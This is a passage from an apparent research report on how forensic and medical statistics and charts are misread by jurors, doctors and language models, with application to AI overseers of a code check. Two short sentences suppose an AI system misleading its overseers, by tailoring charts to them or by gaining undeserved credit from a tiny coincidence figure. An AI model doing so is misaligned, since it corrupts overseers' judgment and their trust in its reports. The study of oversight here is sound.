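Suppose a defendant's DNA matches a trace from a crime scene, one person in a million would match by chance, and the country has 300 million people. Apart from whoever left the trace, about 300 people should match. If there is no other evidence and anyone in the country could have left the DNA, the odds that it came from the defendant start at 1 to 300 million. The match multiplies those odds by a million, to 1 to 300, which is a probability of about 0.3%.

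The source probability error is to say that there is one chance in a million that the DNA came from someone else. The prosecutor's fallacy is to say that there is one chance in a million that the defendant is innocent, which also assumes that whoever left the DNA committed the crime. The defence attorney's fallacy is to say that the match proves little or nothing because 300 other people could have left the DNA. But almost none of those 300 are suspects. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to 1,000 equally likely people, the same match would raise the odds that the defendant left the DNA from 1:999 to about 1,000:1, or a probability of 99.9%.

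The prosecutor's fallacy resembles the mistake of the Harvard doctors who may have turned a 5% false positive rate into a 95% chance of disease. Thompson and Schumann heard it from an experienced prosecutor, who insisted that a match on a blood type found in 10% of people meant a 90% chance of guilt. If the other evidence made guilt 20% likely, the match would raise that to 71%. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) reports that defence lawyers have also used this reasoning, to argue for innocence. Morrison and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any reader's mistake of taking a likelihood ratio of a million to mean odds of a million to one.

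Thompson and Schumann tested whether wording could produce the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy. They gave 144 undergraduates a written case about a masked man who robbed a liquor store. The students estimated the suspect's guilt, then read that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's. Half read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he were innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

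| Final estimate of guilt | 2% chance "if he were innocent" | 2% of people, 20,000 in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 98% (prosecutor's fallacy) | 16 of 72 | 3 of 72 |
| Same as before the hair evidence (defence attorney's fallacy) | 6 of 72 | 12 of 72 |
| Neither | 50 of 72 | 57 of 72 |

So each side's usual wording produced more of the errors that help that side, although about three-quarters of the students made neither error. The measure is rough, because a student who ignored the hair may have distrusted hair comparison, and one who reasoned like the prosecutor but rounded down to 95% would not have been counted as making the error. In a second experiment, students read arguments that contained the two fallacies, and most failed to see what was wrong with at least one of them. In both experiments, students generally gave the match less weight than Bayes' rule requires.

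### DNA and shoeprints

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, compared all three formats in one experiment. The 541 American adults, recruited online, read about a woman assaulted at home by a man whose face she had not seen well. The defendant had been near the scene, but he did not fit her first description and had a believable alibi. At first, participants read that the laboratory's comparison of either DNA or a shoeprint was inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty.

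The researchers then asked participants to suppose that the comparison had produced a match. The expert described it as either moderate evidence (1 in 100, 100 times more likely, or "moderate support") or very strong evidence (1 in a million, a million times more likely, or "very strong support"). With DNA, 24.1% now voted guilty, compared with 9.9% for a shoeprint. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), a later study of 897 mock jurors, similarly found fewer guilty votes when the evidence came from voice comparison than from fingerprints.

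In Thompson and Newman's statistical test of verdicts, the strength of the forensic evidence made a difference when the expert gave random match probabilities, but had no detectable effect when the expert used likelihood ratios or words. The test did not show that this pattern differed between DNA and shoeprint evidence. Thompson and Newman nevertheless conclude that verdicts followed the strength of the DNA evidence in every format, but followed the strength of the shoeprint evidence only with random match probabilities. The evidence for a difference between DNA and shoeprints comes from participants' estimates of the odds of guilt.

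Researchers measure how much weight a reader gives to a match by dividing the reader's odds after the evidence by the odds before it. Morrison and colleagues call the result the effective likelihood ratio. For example, suppose a reader first thinks the defendant is twice as likely to be innocent as guilty, which is odds of guilt of 0.5. After the evidence, the reader thinks he is three times as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is odds of 3. The effective likelihood ratio is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6.

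For shoeprints described with random match probabilities, the average effective likelihood ratio rose from 1.7 for moderate evidence to 11.1 for very strong evidence, after the researchers capped extreme answers. It fell from 4.4 to 1.3 with numerical likelihood ratios and from 2.0 to 1.4 with words, although these drops could be due to chance. For DNA, people gave more weight to the stronger evidence in every format. Thompson and Newman find the shoeprint result hard to explain. They suspect that an expert sounds scientific when saying how many shoes would match, but seems to offer a conclusion without evidence when saying "a million times more likely".

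The answer format also affected the results. About half of the participants typed in odds, and their median effective likelihood ratio was 1.5. The rest ticked one of 17 boxes that ran from "impossible" to "certain", mostly in steps of a factor of ten. Their effective likelihood ratios were about 100 for DNA and 10 for shoeprints, and the format of the expert's testimony made no detectable difference in this group. Thompson and Newman think the boxes better reflect what people believe. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people picked a position on the list and paid little attention to the numbers beside it.

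A match can also be false because the laboratory made a mistake or because someone planted the evidence. Thompson and Newman combine these risks in one formula, where M is the chance of a coincidental match, E the chance of a false report and F the chance of a frame-up:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [F + M(1 − F) + E(1 − M)(1 − F)]

If the chance of a coincidental match is one in a million, the chance of a laboratory error is one in 1,000 and the chance of a frame-up is zero, the likelihood ratio is about 999, not a million. With 1,000 equally likely suspects, the chance that the DNA came from the defendant is then 50% instead of 99.9%. The expert in the experiment said on cross-examination that his figure covered only coincidence, but participants still thought a laboratory error or a frame-up was less likely when the match was described as very strong. An AI system that reports a tiny chance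 that its result is a coincidence might similarly get undeserved credit for having run the test properly, though this is an inference because the experiment had no AI presenter.

Participants felt sure that they had understood the expert, rating their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. But 64% accepted at least one of two statements that contained the source probability error, and 49% accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. People who had accepted different errors also voted differently:

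| Errors accepted | Participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Source probability error only | 192 | 32% |
| Defence attorney's fallacy only | 97 | 3% |
| Both | 152 | 5% |
| Neither | 66 | 15% |

The table doesn't prove that the errors changed the verdicts, because someone who already thinks the defendant is guilty may be more likely to agree with a statement that makes the match sound conclusive.

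### Strong evidence, small changes of mind

In most experiments, jurors give match statistics too little weight, though some American courts have kept these statistics out of trials for fear that jurors would be overawed by them. *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence* (Nance and Morris, 2005) found that members of an Illinois jury pool undervalued DNA matches. Some ways of presenting and explaining the random match probability made them undervalue the matches less, without leading them into fallacies.

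A chart for converting a starting probability into a final one apparently did not help much. Nance and Morris gave some people a likelihood ratio of at least 4,000, and Morrison and colleagues put the median effective likelihood ratio at 7, with or without a chart. In an earlier Nance and Morris study, with a likelihood ratio of 25, the medians were 4.5 to 9.0 without a chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with one. Both charts used probabilities. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests a table of odds instead, which would make the multiplication easier to see.

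Nance and Morris also told some jurors how often laboratories make errors. The error rates were high enough that jurors should have given the match less weight, but the information either had no visible effect or made them more willing to convict. Disclosing a weakness therefore does not guarantee that readers will allow for it.

Describing weak evidence in words can push readers in the wrong direction. Kristy Martire and colleagues (2013, 2014) told mock jurors that a shoeprint gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's case, and the typical participant then thought the defendant less likely to be guilty than before. They named this the weak-evidence effect. Morrison and colleagues report that in the 2014 experiment it appeared in 64% of participants who read only the verbal statement, 38% who saw a mark on an unnumbered line, 32% who read the statement along with the whole verbal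 scale, and 13% who read a numerical likelihood ratio. The effect did not appear when the expert said there was weak support for the defence.

One possible reason is that people expect a party to present its best evidence, so they take "weak support" as a sign that it has nothing better. If so, the effect may be weaker when the presenter seems neutral. The effect still matters for the code check, because a likelihood ratio of 8.3 counts as weak support on the European scale. An overseer who read "weak support for a fault" might approve the change more readily than if there had been no flag.

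### What 17 papers add up to

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers, published between 1996 and 2025, in which people had to interpret numerical likelihood ratios. They wanted to find the best format for presenting these ratios, and organised the results around three signs of understanding. Sensitivity means giving more weight to stronger evidence. Orthodoxy means multiplying one's prior odds by the likelihood ratio the expert gave, as Bayes' rule requires. Coherence means avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy and the weak-evidence effect.

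Most studies found that people were sensitive to the strength of the evidence in every format tested, but nearly all compared only two values. The few that compared more suggest that people may not respond gradually as evidence gets stronger. In one experiment, participants gave about the same weight to likelihood ratios of 5 and 55. They gave more weight to ratios of 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about the same weight to each of those three. Morrison and colleagues propose that people have a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450 and treat all values on the same side of it alike. If that is right, an overseer would give about the same weight to one flag from the code check (a likelihood ratio of 8.3) as to two independent flags (about 70). The proposal is based on a comparison of existing studies, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

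No format led people to change their odds by the likelihood ratio they were given. Groups who read a likelihood ratio of a million often had a median effective likelihood ratio, the factor by which their odds actually changed, below 10. Some of that gap comes from the design of the experiments. A participant who must answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99 cannot show an effective likelihood ratio above 9,801. Seven of the papers gave a likelihood ratio for whether a trace came from the defendant but asked participants about guilt, which also depends on other evidence.

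Jurors may also have good reasons to discount a number if they doubt the laboratory or the method. Thompson and Newman's data suggest that such doubts only partly explain the discounting. Participants who answered in odds also estimated the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and frame-up. Their estimates implied a median likelihood ratio of 98, but they changed their odds by a median factor of 1.5.

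For coherence, the choice of format seems to involve a trade-off. Numbers protect better against the weak-evidence effect. Words might protect better against the prosecutor's fallacy, but this is much less certain, because the measured rate of that fallacy depends heavily on how researchers test for it. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 86% of people given likelihood ratios accepted at least one fallacious statement, compared with 78% given random match probabilities and 26% given words. People tended to accept whichever fallacious statement sounded most like the expert's testimony, and neither sounded like the verbal testimony. A 2021 study by Bali and colleagues found high rates for all three formats (93%, 74% and 84%, respectively).

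When researchers instead inferred the fallacy from people's own estimates, the rates ranged from 2% to 17%. Agreement with a written statement may show little about how someone reasons. In the slides *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence*, Thompson reports that 80% of participants accepted an incorrect reading of a likelihood ratio for a voice recording, and 72% accepted the correct one.

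Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, found that few people used a likelihood ratio correctly even after an expert explained it. Participants watched a video in which an expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a voice recording, and some also heard the expert explain what the number meant. After the researchers set aside ambiguous cases, 7 of the 232 people who heard the explanation changed their odds by the right amount, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it. Of those who heard the explanation, 13% committed the prosecutor's fallacy, compared with 17% of the others, a difference too small to count as evidence that the explanation helped.

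The explanation had a flaw that may have hidden some benefit. Its first example started from even odds, where the final odds equal the likelihood ratio. A reader who commits the prosecutor's fallacy therefore gets the right answer and may learn the wrong lesson.

Bali and Martire (2025) gave mock jurors an entire expert report instead of a short extract. They found no significant difference in the weight jurors would give the report, whether it used random match probabilities, likelihood ratios, verbal statements or plain categorical conclusions. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, notes that this seems to conflict with earlier studies and that a key difference is the use of a full report. Other parts of a report may matter more than the sentence containing the number. But participants rated the weight of the whole report, so the result doesn't show that they understood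 the number equally well in each format.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. None of the 17 papers tested an obvious candidate, a likelihood ratio expressed in words, such as "the observations are much more probable if the DNA came from the defendant than if it came from someone else". The verbal statements in the experiments all used the word "support", which leaves out the comparison of probabilities that defines a likelihood ratio.

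### Lawyers and judges

Morrison and colleagues did not include natural frequencies among the main formats they compared. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence*, tested them with law students and jurists, and argue that they improve understanding of DNA evidence. The same researchers, with Ulrich Hoffrage, had already recommended the format for both medicine and law in *Communicating statistical information* (2000). In the earlier example, an expert would say that one person among 300 million left the DNA and matches, and that about 300 of the others also match, so the reader only has to see that the defendant is one of about 301 people who match.

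Although a count of other people who would match is clear, it also led some of Thompson and Schumann's students to ignore the hair evidence. An expert who tells a court that 300 other people would match therefore also has to say how many of them could realistically have committed the crime. Medical reports avoid this problem when the patient comes from the same population as the counts.

Legal training reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In a 1998 study that Morrison and colleagues describe, Taroni and Aitken showed people extracts from real trials, three of which contained the prosecutor's fallacy. Forensic-medicine students accepted these as correct 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% of the time, and criminal-justice professionals 15% of the time. *Statistics in the Jury Box* summarises earlier research on DNA evidence in which jurists, like students and mock jurors,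 tended to misjudge the evidential value of a match.

Judges have made such mistakes in real cases. Morrison and colleagues say that many rulings misunderstand likelihood ratios. They call R v T, a 2010 decision on shoeprint evidence by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, an infamous example. Specialists published several replies to the ruling, including a position statement with 31 authors and supporters. The ruling shows that senior judges can misread these figures even with lawyers on both sides to correct them, though one case can't show how often this happens.

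*The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation* (2025) finds that an institution's perceived authority influences how criminal-justice professionals assess its evidence. Engineers might likewise be less critical of a report from a model they regard as the best available, although the study did not involve AI.

A report can also look complete but lack information its readers need. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* (Martire and van Golde, 2026) examined the reports and testimony of several experts in one Australian criminal case. The evidence was usually detailed, but it often left out the experts' ability and consistency, and much of the other information was brief or generic. Jurors cannot tell how far to trust a likelihood ratio, in any format, if they don't know how often the expert is wrong.

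## Which pictures of numbers help, and which mislead?

Jurors usually get match statistics as numbers or words. Medical researchers have also tried drawing the numbers, hoping that readers who can see one group inside another will have less to work out. They mostly use icon arrays, tree diagrams, two-by-two tables and bar charts. Each can show how a part relates to the whole, but a designer can also leave the whole out.

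### The code check as a picture

An icon array is a grid of symbols, one for each member of a group, with the affected members marked. For the code check, the array could have 1,000 small squares in 25 rows of 40, with the 10 faulty changes dark and the rest pale. A ring surrounds each change that the check flagged, 8 dark squares and 95 pale ones. Nearly all the ringed squares are pale, so the reader can see that most flagged changes are not faulty.

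A tree diagram starts with one box for all 1,000 changes, which branches into 10 faulty and 990 sound changes. The faulty box splits into 8 flagged and 2 unflagged, and the sound box into 95 flagged and 895 unflagged. Each number sits below the group it belongs to, but the flagged changes are on two different branches, so a reader who wants to know what share of them are faulty has to find both numbers and add them. If the tree splits by flag first, one box holds all 103 flagged changes, and the 8 faulty ones are directly below it. Whoever draws the tree therefore decides which question is easiest to answer from it.

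A two-by-two table, like the one that introduced this example, avoids that choice because it gives totals for both rows and columns. The 8 flagged faulty changes are in the same row as the total of 103 flagged changes. However, the table doesn't show size visually, since the 8 takes up as much room as the 895. A stacked bar 103 units tall, with the bottom 8 units dark, shows how small the faulty share is. But a chart with one bar at 80% for faulty changes and another at 9.6% for sound ones makes a flag look very convincing and omits the base rate.

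In experiments by Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2017), university students did better with a "unit square" than with a tree diagram. A unit square is a two-by-two table in which each cell's area is proportional to its count. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler attribute this result to the square showing the group that matters as a shape, while the tree gives it only as numbers.

### Seeing the whole group

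Denominator neglect is the tendency to pay more attention to the number affected than to the total. Suppose one part of a codebase has 9 faults in 100 changes and another has 12 faults in 1,000. A reader who notices only the 9 and the 12 will worry more about the second part, although faults are 7.5 times as common in the first. Two icon arrays that show every change as a square, dark if it has a fault and pale if not, would make the mistake hard to miss, because the first would have 9 dark squares among 91 pale ones and the second 12 among 988.

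*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, says that visual displays can reduce denominator neglect and the influence of framing and anecdotes. It adds that people differ in how well they read graphs, so a picture does not help everyone equally.

Pictures might help readers with weak number skills the most, since a picture replaces some of the arithmetic. Galesic and colleagues (2009) tested this with medical problems about aspirin and an invented drug. *Decision making with visualizations* summarises the study as showing that drawings of natural frequencies helped people overcome low numeracy.

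### What pictures add to good numbers

Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) found that visual aids improved doctors' and patients' inferences from medical tests even when the numbers were already natural frequencies. For an overseer who already gets natural frequencies, testing whether a picture adds anything to them is more useful than comparing a picture with percentages or with no clear numbers at all, as many experiments do. *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments* lists the 2013 study among six publications that report benefits from visual formats.

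*Too Worried to Judge* also found that icons worked better than written frequencies in scenarios about breast cancer and hypertension. Readers rated icons as easier to understand, with average difficulty scores of 3.0 and 2.9 for the two scenarios, compared with 4.1 and 3.7 for written frequencies. Readers who saw icons also correctly rated the final probability of disease as different in the two scenarios (3.9 and 5.2). Those who saw written frequencies gave closer ratings (4.4 and 4.9), and the difference was not reliable.

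Pictures and counts help in some of the same ways, and McDowell and Jacobs found that counts help less alongside a picture. Fenwick and colleagues conclude that visual aids reliably improve Bayesian reasoning because they clarify which group each number refers to. If so, a picture should add little when the text already makes the groups clear, or when the question involves only one simple probability.

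Two experiments in the Netherlands fit that expectation. Van Strien-Knippenberg, Timmermans and colleagues (2024), in *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70*, asked 219 women without breast cancer to imagine having it, and showed them ten-year survival rates for three treatment options. The women saw a bar graph, an icon array or a block of text for each option. About the same share correctly answered all three questions about which option was better (84% with text or bars and 82% with icons). On four questions about exact numbers, 42% got everything right with text, 36% with bars and 30% with icons, but these differences could be due to chance.

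The text was hard to improve on because it was well organised and needed no legend. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. In their second experiment, with 282 women, drawings of how often side effects occur did not improve understanding either. Among women who saw the drawings without any description of the side effects, those with lower health literacy felt better informed than those with higher health literacy (4.4 compared with 3.9 out of 5). An overseer's belief that they understood a chart is therefore poor evidence that the chart improved their understanding.

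The size of the grid also matters. Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, randomly assigned 858 people in the UK to one of seven ways of showing risks, including plain words. When asked whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was larger, 15% of those shown grids of 10 human figures answered wrongly, compared with 2% of those shown grids of 100. On a grid of 10, those risks amount to a fifth and two-fifths of one figure. Participants scored high on most other comparisons with every format, which is unsurprising when 86% of them had a university education.

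Participants who got none or two of the four numeracy questions right preferred the grid of 10, although they compared risks less accurately with it. The analysis was descriptive and the groups were small, but this is a reason to test how accurately readers use a picture instead of asking them which one they like. The code check needs a grid of 1,000 because the flagged faulty changes would fill only 0.8 of a square on a grid of 100.

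### What holds across studies

The widest survey of this research is Making Numbers Meaningful, a series of reviews that found 316 articles, published up to 2020, on communicating health probabilities to patients and other lay readers. The reviewers sort the evidence by what the reader has to do. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, cover reading and using single probabilities. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, cover the difference between probabilities, such as the effect of a drug. These are the main results for graphics that the two reviews grade as moderate or strong:

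| Reader's task | What helped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Remember one probability | Icons shaped like people, instead of blocks | Strong |
| Pick the largest or smallest of several | Affected icons grouped together, instead of scattered | Moderate |
| Calculate with single probabilities | Numbers and a graphic together, instead of either alone | Moderate |
| Calculate the difference between two | A graphic added to the numbers | Strong |
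| Find the group with the best survival at a given time | Survival curves, instead of mortality curves | Strong |

The reviewers rated most of the evidence on these tasks as weak or insufficient. They can grade evidence as strong from two consistent findings, and the grade reflects confidence in the direction of an effect, not its size.

For looking up or remembering a single probability, neither numbers nor graphics are clearly better. Ancker and colleagues found 11 comparisons with conflicting results. In two similar studies by Tait and colleagues, readers did better with icon arrays in one and with a table of numbers in the other. In a study by Hawley and colleagues, a table was best for reading how many people were affected, but worse than graphics for finding differences. Few studies have tested flow charts, which resemble trees, on these simpler tasks. Dolan and colleagues found that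 people picked out the larger chance equally well from a flow chart and from a list of the same numbers.

The case for pictures is somewhat better when readers compare two probabilities. Benda and colleagues conclude that adding graphics to the numbers helps readers calculate a difference, but their review includes only three findings that compare numbers with graphics on this task. They also found strong evidence that readers calculate differences more easily from rates such as "25 in 100 and 5 in 100" than from percentages or from "1 in 4 and 1 in 20". Pairs of icon arrays and pairs of bars worked about equally well, so any benefit from a graphic may depend more on showing both quantities against their totals than on the shape of the symbols.

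*How Time-Trend Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Sharma, Ancker and colleagues, 2025) is a separate review of trends over time. Some experiments on single probabilities also used data that changed over time. In one, people remembered the numbers equally well from a line graph and from sets of pie charts, bar charts or icon arrays. In two others, people were better at choosing the medicine with higher survival at a given time from curves showing the share of patients alive than from curves showing the share who had died. Both curves contain the same information, but readers have to work out survival from the mortality curve.

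None of these reviews covers Bayesian problems like the code check. The article on such problems was still in development when *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) introduced the series. The modest results for single probabilities and differences therefore do not contradict the larger gains that Fenwick and colleagues describe for Bayesian reasoning.

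Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of graphics. The 24 that used animation or interaction did not, as a whole, show strong evidence that readers understood these graphics better than still ones. The designs included spinners that readers could click, icons that moved to show randomness, displays that revealed one group at a time, and exercises in which readers drew the chart themselves.

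Some animated and interactive graphics made things worse. In one study, people were worse at picking the larger probability from animated icon arrays than from still ones. In another, people who drew their own graph were worse at choosing the best treatment. Some of the positive results came from experiments that compared an animation with numbers alone, so a still picture might have helped just as much. A study of 36 students found that a step-by-step display improved Bayesian reasoning compared with a still one, but a similar experiment found no advantage. Ancker and colleagues suggest that movement may distract readers from judging how large the probability is. They also acknowledge that researchers may not yet have tested the best designs.

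### Accurate pictures that distort

The simplest way to mislead with an icon array is to leave out the unaffected people. A row of 4 dark icons and a grid of 4 dark and 96 pale icons can both represent a 4% risk. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that the row makes the risk seem larger. Of ten findings comparing graphics with and without the whole group, five highly credible ones showed this effect on perceived probability, and most of the others showed no difference.

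A full icon array also affects how large a probability seems. People perceive a probability as lower when they see it as a full array than when they read it as a number, and as higher when they see only the affected icons. A presenter can therefore make the same 4% seem larger or smaller by choosing the picture. Adding a full array to a written rate, however, did not generally change how large the rate seemed. Adding only the affected icons may do harm even with the correct rate beside them, since in two experiments readers then answered questions about the probability less accurately.

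The evidence that these pictures change decisions is much weaker. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence of effects on behaviour or intentions only for anecdotes, gain and loss frames, and writing a risk as "1 in X". An incomplete array might make an overseer more worried about a flagged change without changing whether they approve it. But researchers measured immediate impressions much more often than later behaviour, so the lack of evidence does not show that the pictures leave decisions unchanged.

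Readers also make errors when risks are given out of different totals, such as "1 in 40" and "1 in 20", because they have to compare the totals as well as the numbers affected. The reviewers found strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when the totals match. In an experiment by Stone and colleagues, people ranked diseases poorly when the rates had different totals, and adding rows of icons to represent the people affected did not help.

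A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten, can make small risks look large. A 1% risk sits halfway along a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, but almost at the left edge of an ordinary scale from zero to 100%. In all five findings that compared a logarithmic line with "1 in X" numbers, the line increased perceived probability or worry. These lines also displayed other risks for comparison, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the effect came from the scale.

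A truncated axis starts above zero. Suppose one code check catches 80% of faulty changes and another catches 84%. On an axis that starts at zero, the second bar is 5% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 75%, the bars are 5 and 9 units tall, so the second is 80% taller, even though every label on the chart is still correct.

The reviews of health research contain little on truncated axes. In one experiment, Okan and colleagues found that people were worse at identifying the largest or smallest value when the axis began at 400 instead of zero, but Ancker and colleagues consider this single finding insufficient. Better evidence comes from five experiments by Yang and colleagues (2021), in which truncated bar charts made differences look larger to about 84% of participants. The effect persisted after people had learned how truncation misleads, and people with better graph-reading skills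 were no less affected. Doctoral students were susceptible too, though those in quantitative fields were slightly less so when they had received no warning.

The researchers chose each of these charts in advance, so we can only infer that an AI system could mislead people more by adapting its charts to a particular overseer.

Instructions on how to judge a difference may help readers more than general warnings about charts. Benda and colleagues describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which women read a short explanation of when a small difference matters (a millimetre matters in surgery, for example, but not when comparing two people's heights). The explanation made the women better at recognising that two similar probabilities were about equal, but adding a bar chart did not.

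Instructions can also have drawbacks. Mühlbauer and colleagues added a note on how to read a table of drug effects. The note helped people find the difference between two probabilities but made them worse at finding the individual numbers.

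## Do weaker AI judges read numbers better in some formats?

The formats that help people read numbers mostly compensate for limits in human memory, attention and schooling. Natural frequencies save a reader some multiplication, and a full icon array keeps the unaffected cases in view. Language models have different limits. A model may multiply decimals correctly and still change its answer because of a word that a person would hardly notice. A format that works for physicians and jurors may therefore not work for an AI overseer, and the only way to find out is to test the models.

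The evidence is strongest on gain and loss wording, weaker on charts and displays of evidence, and only indirect on natural frequencies. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. The results still matter because an overseer may well be a small or older model.

### Bayesian word problems

Psychologists began testing chatbots on the mammogram problem soon after ChatGPT came out. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave it to ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August, when they added GPT-4. ChatGPT-3.5 answered correctly in March and wrongly in August. Bard answered wrongly in March, repeating the base rate, and correctly in August. GPT-4 was correct in its only test. Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both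 GPT models gave the base rate and Bard gave the true positive rate, which are the two mistakes that most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists made. These models are now obsolete, and a single trial proves little, since two of the three changed their answers within six months.

Later models write out their reasoning before they answer. Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, gave three of them a children's puzzle about a card hidden in one of three books, one of which is beside a cat. The card is beside the cat 90% of the time. The cat says the card is not there, but it lies 20% of the time when the card is there and 10% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 cases, the card is beside the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of them. The card is elsewhere in the other 10, and the cat truthfully says so in 9. The card is therefore beside the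 cat in 18 of the 27 cases where the cat denies it, or 67%.

Araya ran the puzzle in February 2025 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, always with the clues in percentages. Without a hint, none of them used natural frequencies. DeepSeek chose the right book by applying Bayes' rule, o3-mini chose the wrong one, and Gemini chose correctly in one of two runs but reasoned poorly in both. When Araya told the models to use natural frequencies, all three chose the right book, but only o3-mini calculated the probability correctly. It did so twice, once with Bayes' rule and once by counting 180 of 270 cases. DeepSeek switched between percentages and counts over 7,344 words and arrived at 50%. Araya compares this to Weber and colleagues' finding that people tend to convert natural frequencies back into probabilities.

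The models had to produce the counts themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better if the puzzle had supplied the counts. Each prompt ran only once or twice, and the models had to work out from coordinates which book lay beside the cat.

An overseer can also state sensible rates and then draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested this with GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025 version), running 420 sessions with each. The model was told that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. It estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery.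 Vitali and Banaji then applied Bayes' rule to the model's own figures.

In almost every session the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies a 100% probability that the doctor operated. GPT-4o tended to give a lower probability. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions in which it had already stated the rates, but its median answer was 95% when the question about rates came last. Order had a smaller effect on people who did the same task in an earlier experiment. The inconsistency is slight, and Vitali and Banaji consider both models close to optimal in practice. Asking for the rates first made Claude's answers consistent, but its certainty then depended on the 0% figure, which the human participants would not have accepted because they thought that some nurses operate.

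The same models rated other people harshly for reasoning from base rates. After solving a similar problem about pilots, they read about a person who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had performed surgery. On a seven-point scale for accuracy, Claude's median rating was 1 and GPT-4o's was 2. An AI overseer might mark down a sound report for using a base rate about a social group, though neither model was reviewing a report here.

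None of these three studies tested the same model on the same problem in both percentages and natural frequencies, so they don't show whether natural frequencies, the format that helps people most, also help current models.

### The chance of success or the chance of failure

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested gain and loss frames much more thoroughly. They wrote 240 situations in which someone asks for advice on health, money, education and careers, or legal matters. In one, the person is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. They presented each situation with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), each in gain, loss and neutral wording, which makes 2,880 prompts. The gain version of the start-up question might give a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome,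 and the loss version a 40% chance that it will not. Two people checked that each pair described the same decision.

Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendations differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 comparisons (32.4%). Only 42 of those changes were between "yes" and "no", and the other 98% were into or out of "uncertain". When the recommendation changed, loss wording nearly always made it less favourable. It went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in 681, which together make up 92% of the changes.

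| Model | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average; the other six average about 27%. But the newest models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed their advice in more than a fifth of comparisons. GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the smaller and older GPT-4.1-mini.

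The models also rated the same action as riskier under loss wording. On a five-point scale, the difference was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 when it was 80%. Human readers who did not know which wording a model had seen also rated the explanations it gave under loss wording as presenting more risk, by an average of 0.27 points.

Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test to separate framing from chance. They rewrote 32 of the situations in everyday language and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when it was opposite. The ranking of the models was less stable than this framing effect. Claude changed its advice in 32.0% of comparisons and Gemini in 14.1%, the reverse of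 their order in the table.

The smaller test also compared two fixes. The first, canonicalization, replaced either wording with a single sentence that gives both chances, such as 60% for a positive outcome and 40% for none. The second was an instruction for the model to work out both chances itself and ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms.

| Version of the prompt | Recommendations that changed | Extra risk rating under loss wording |
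|---|---|---|
| Everyday wording, no repair | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to ignore framing | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalization | 6.7% | −0.01 |

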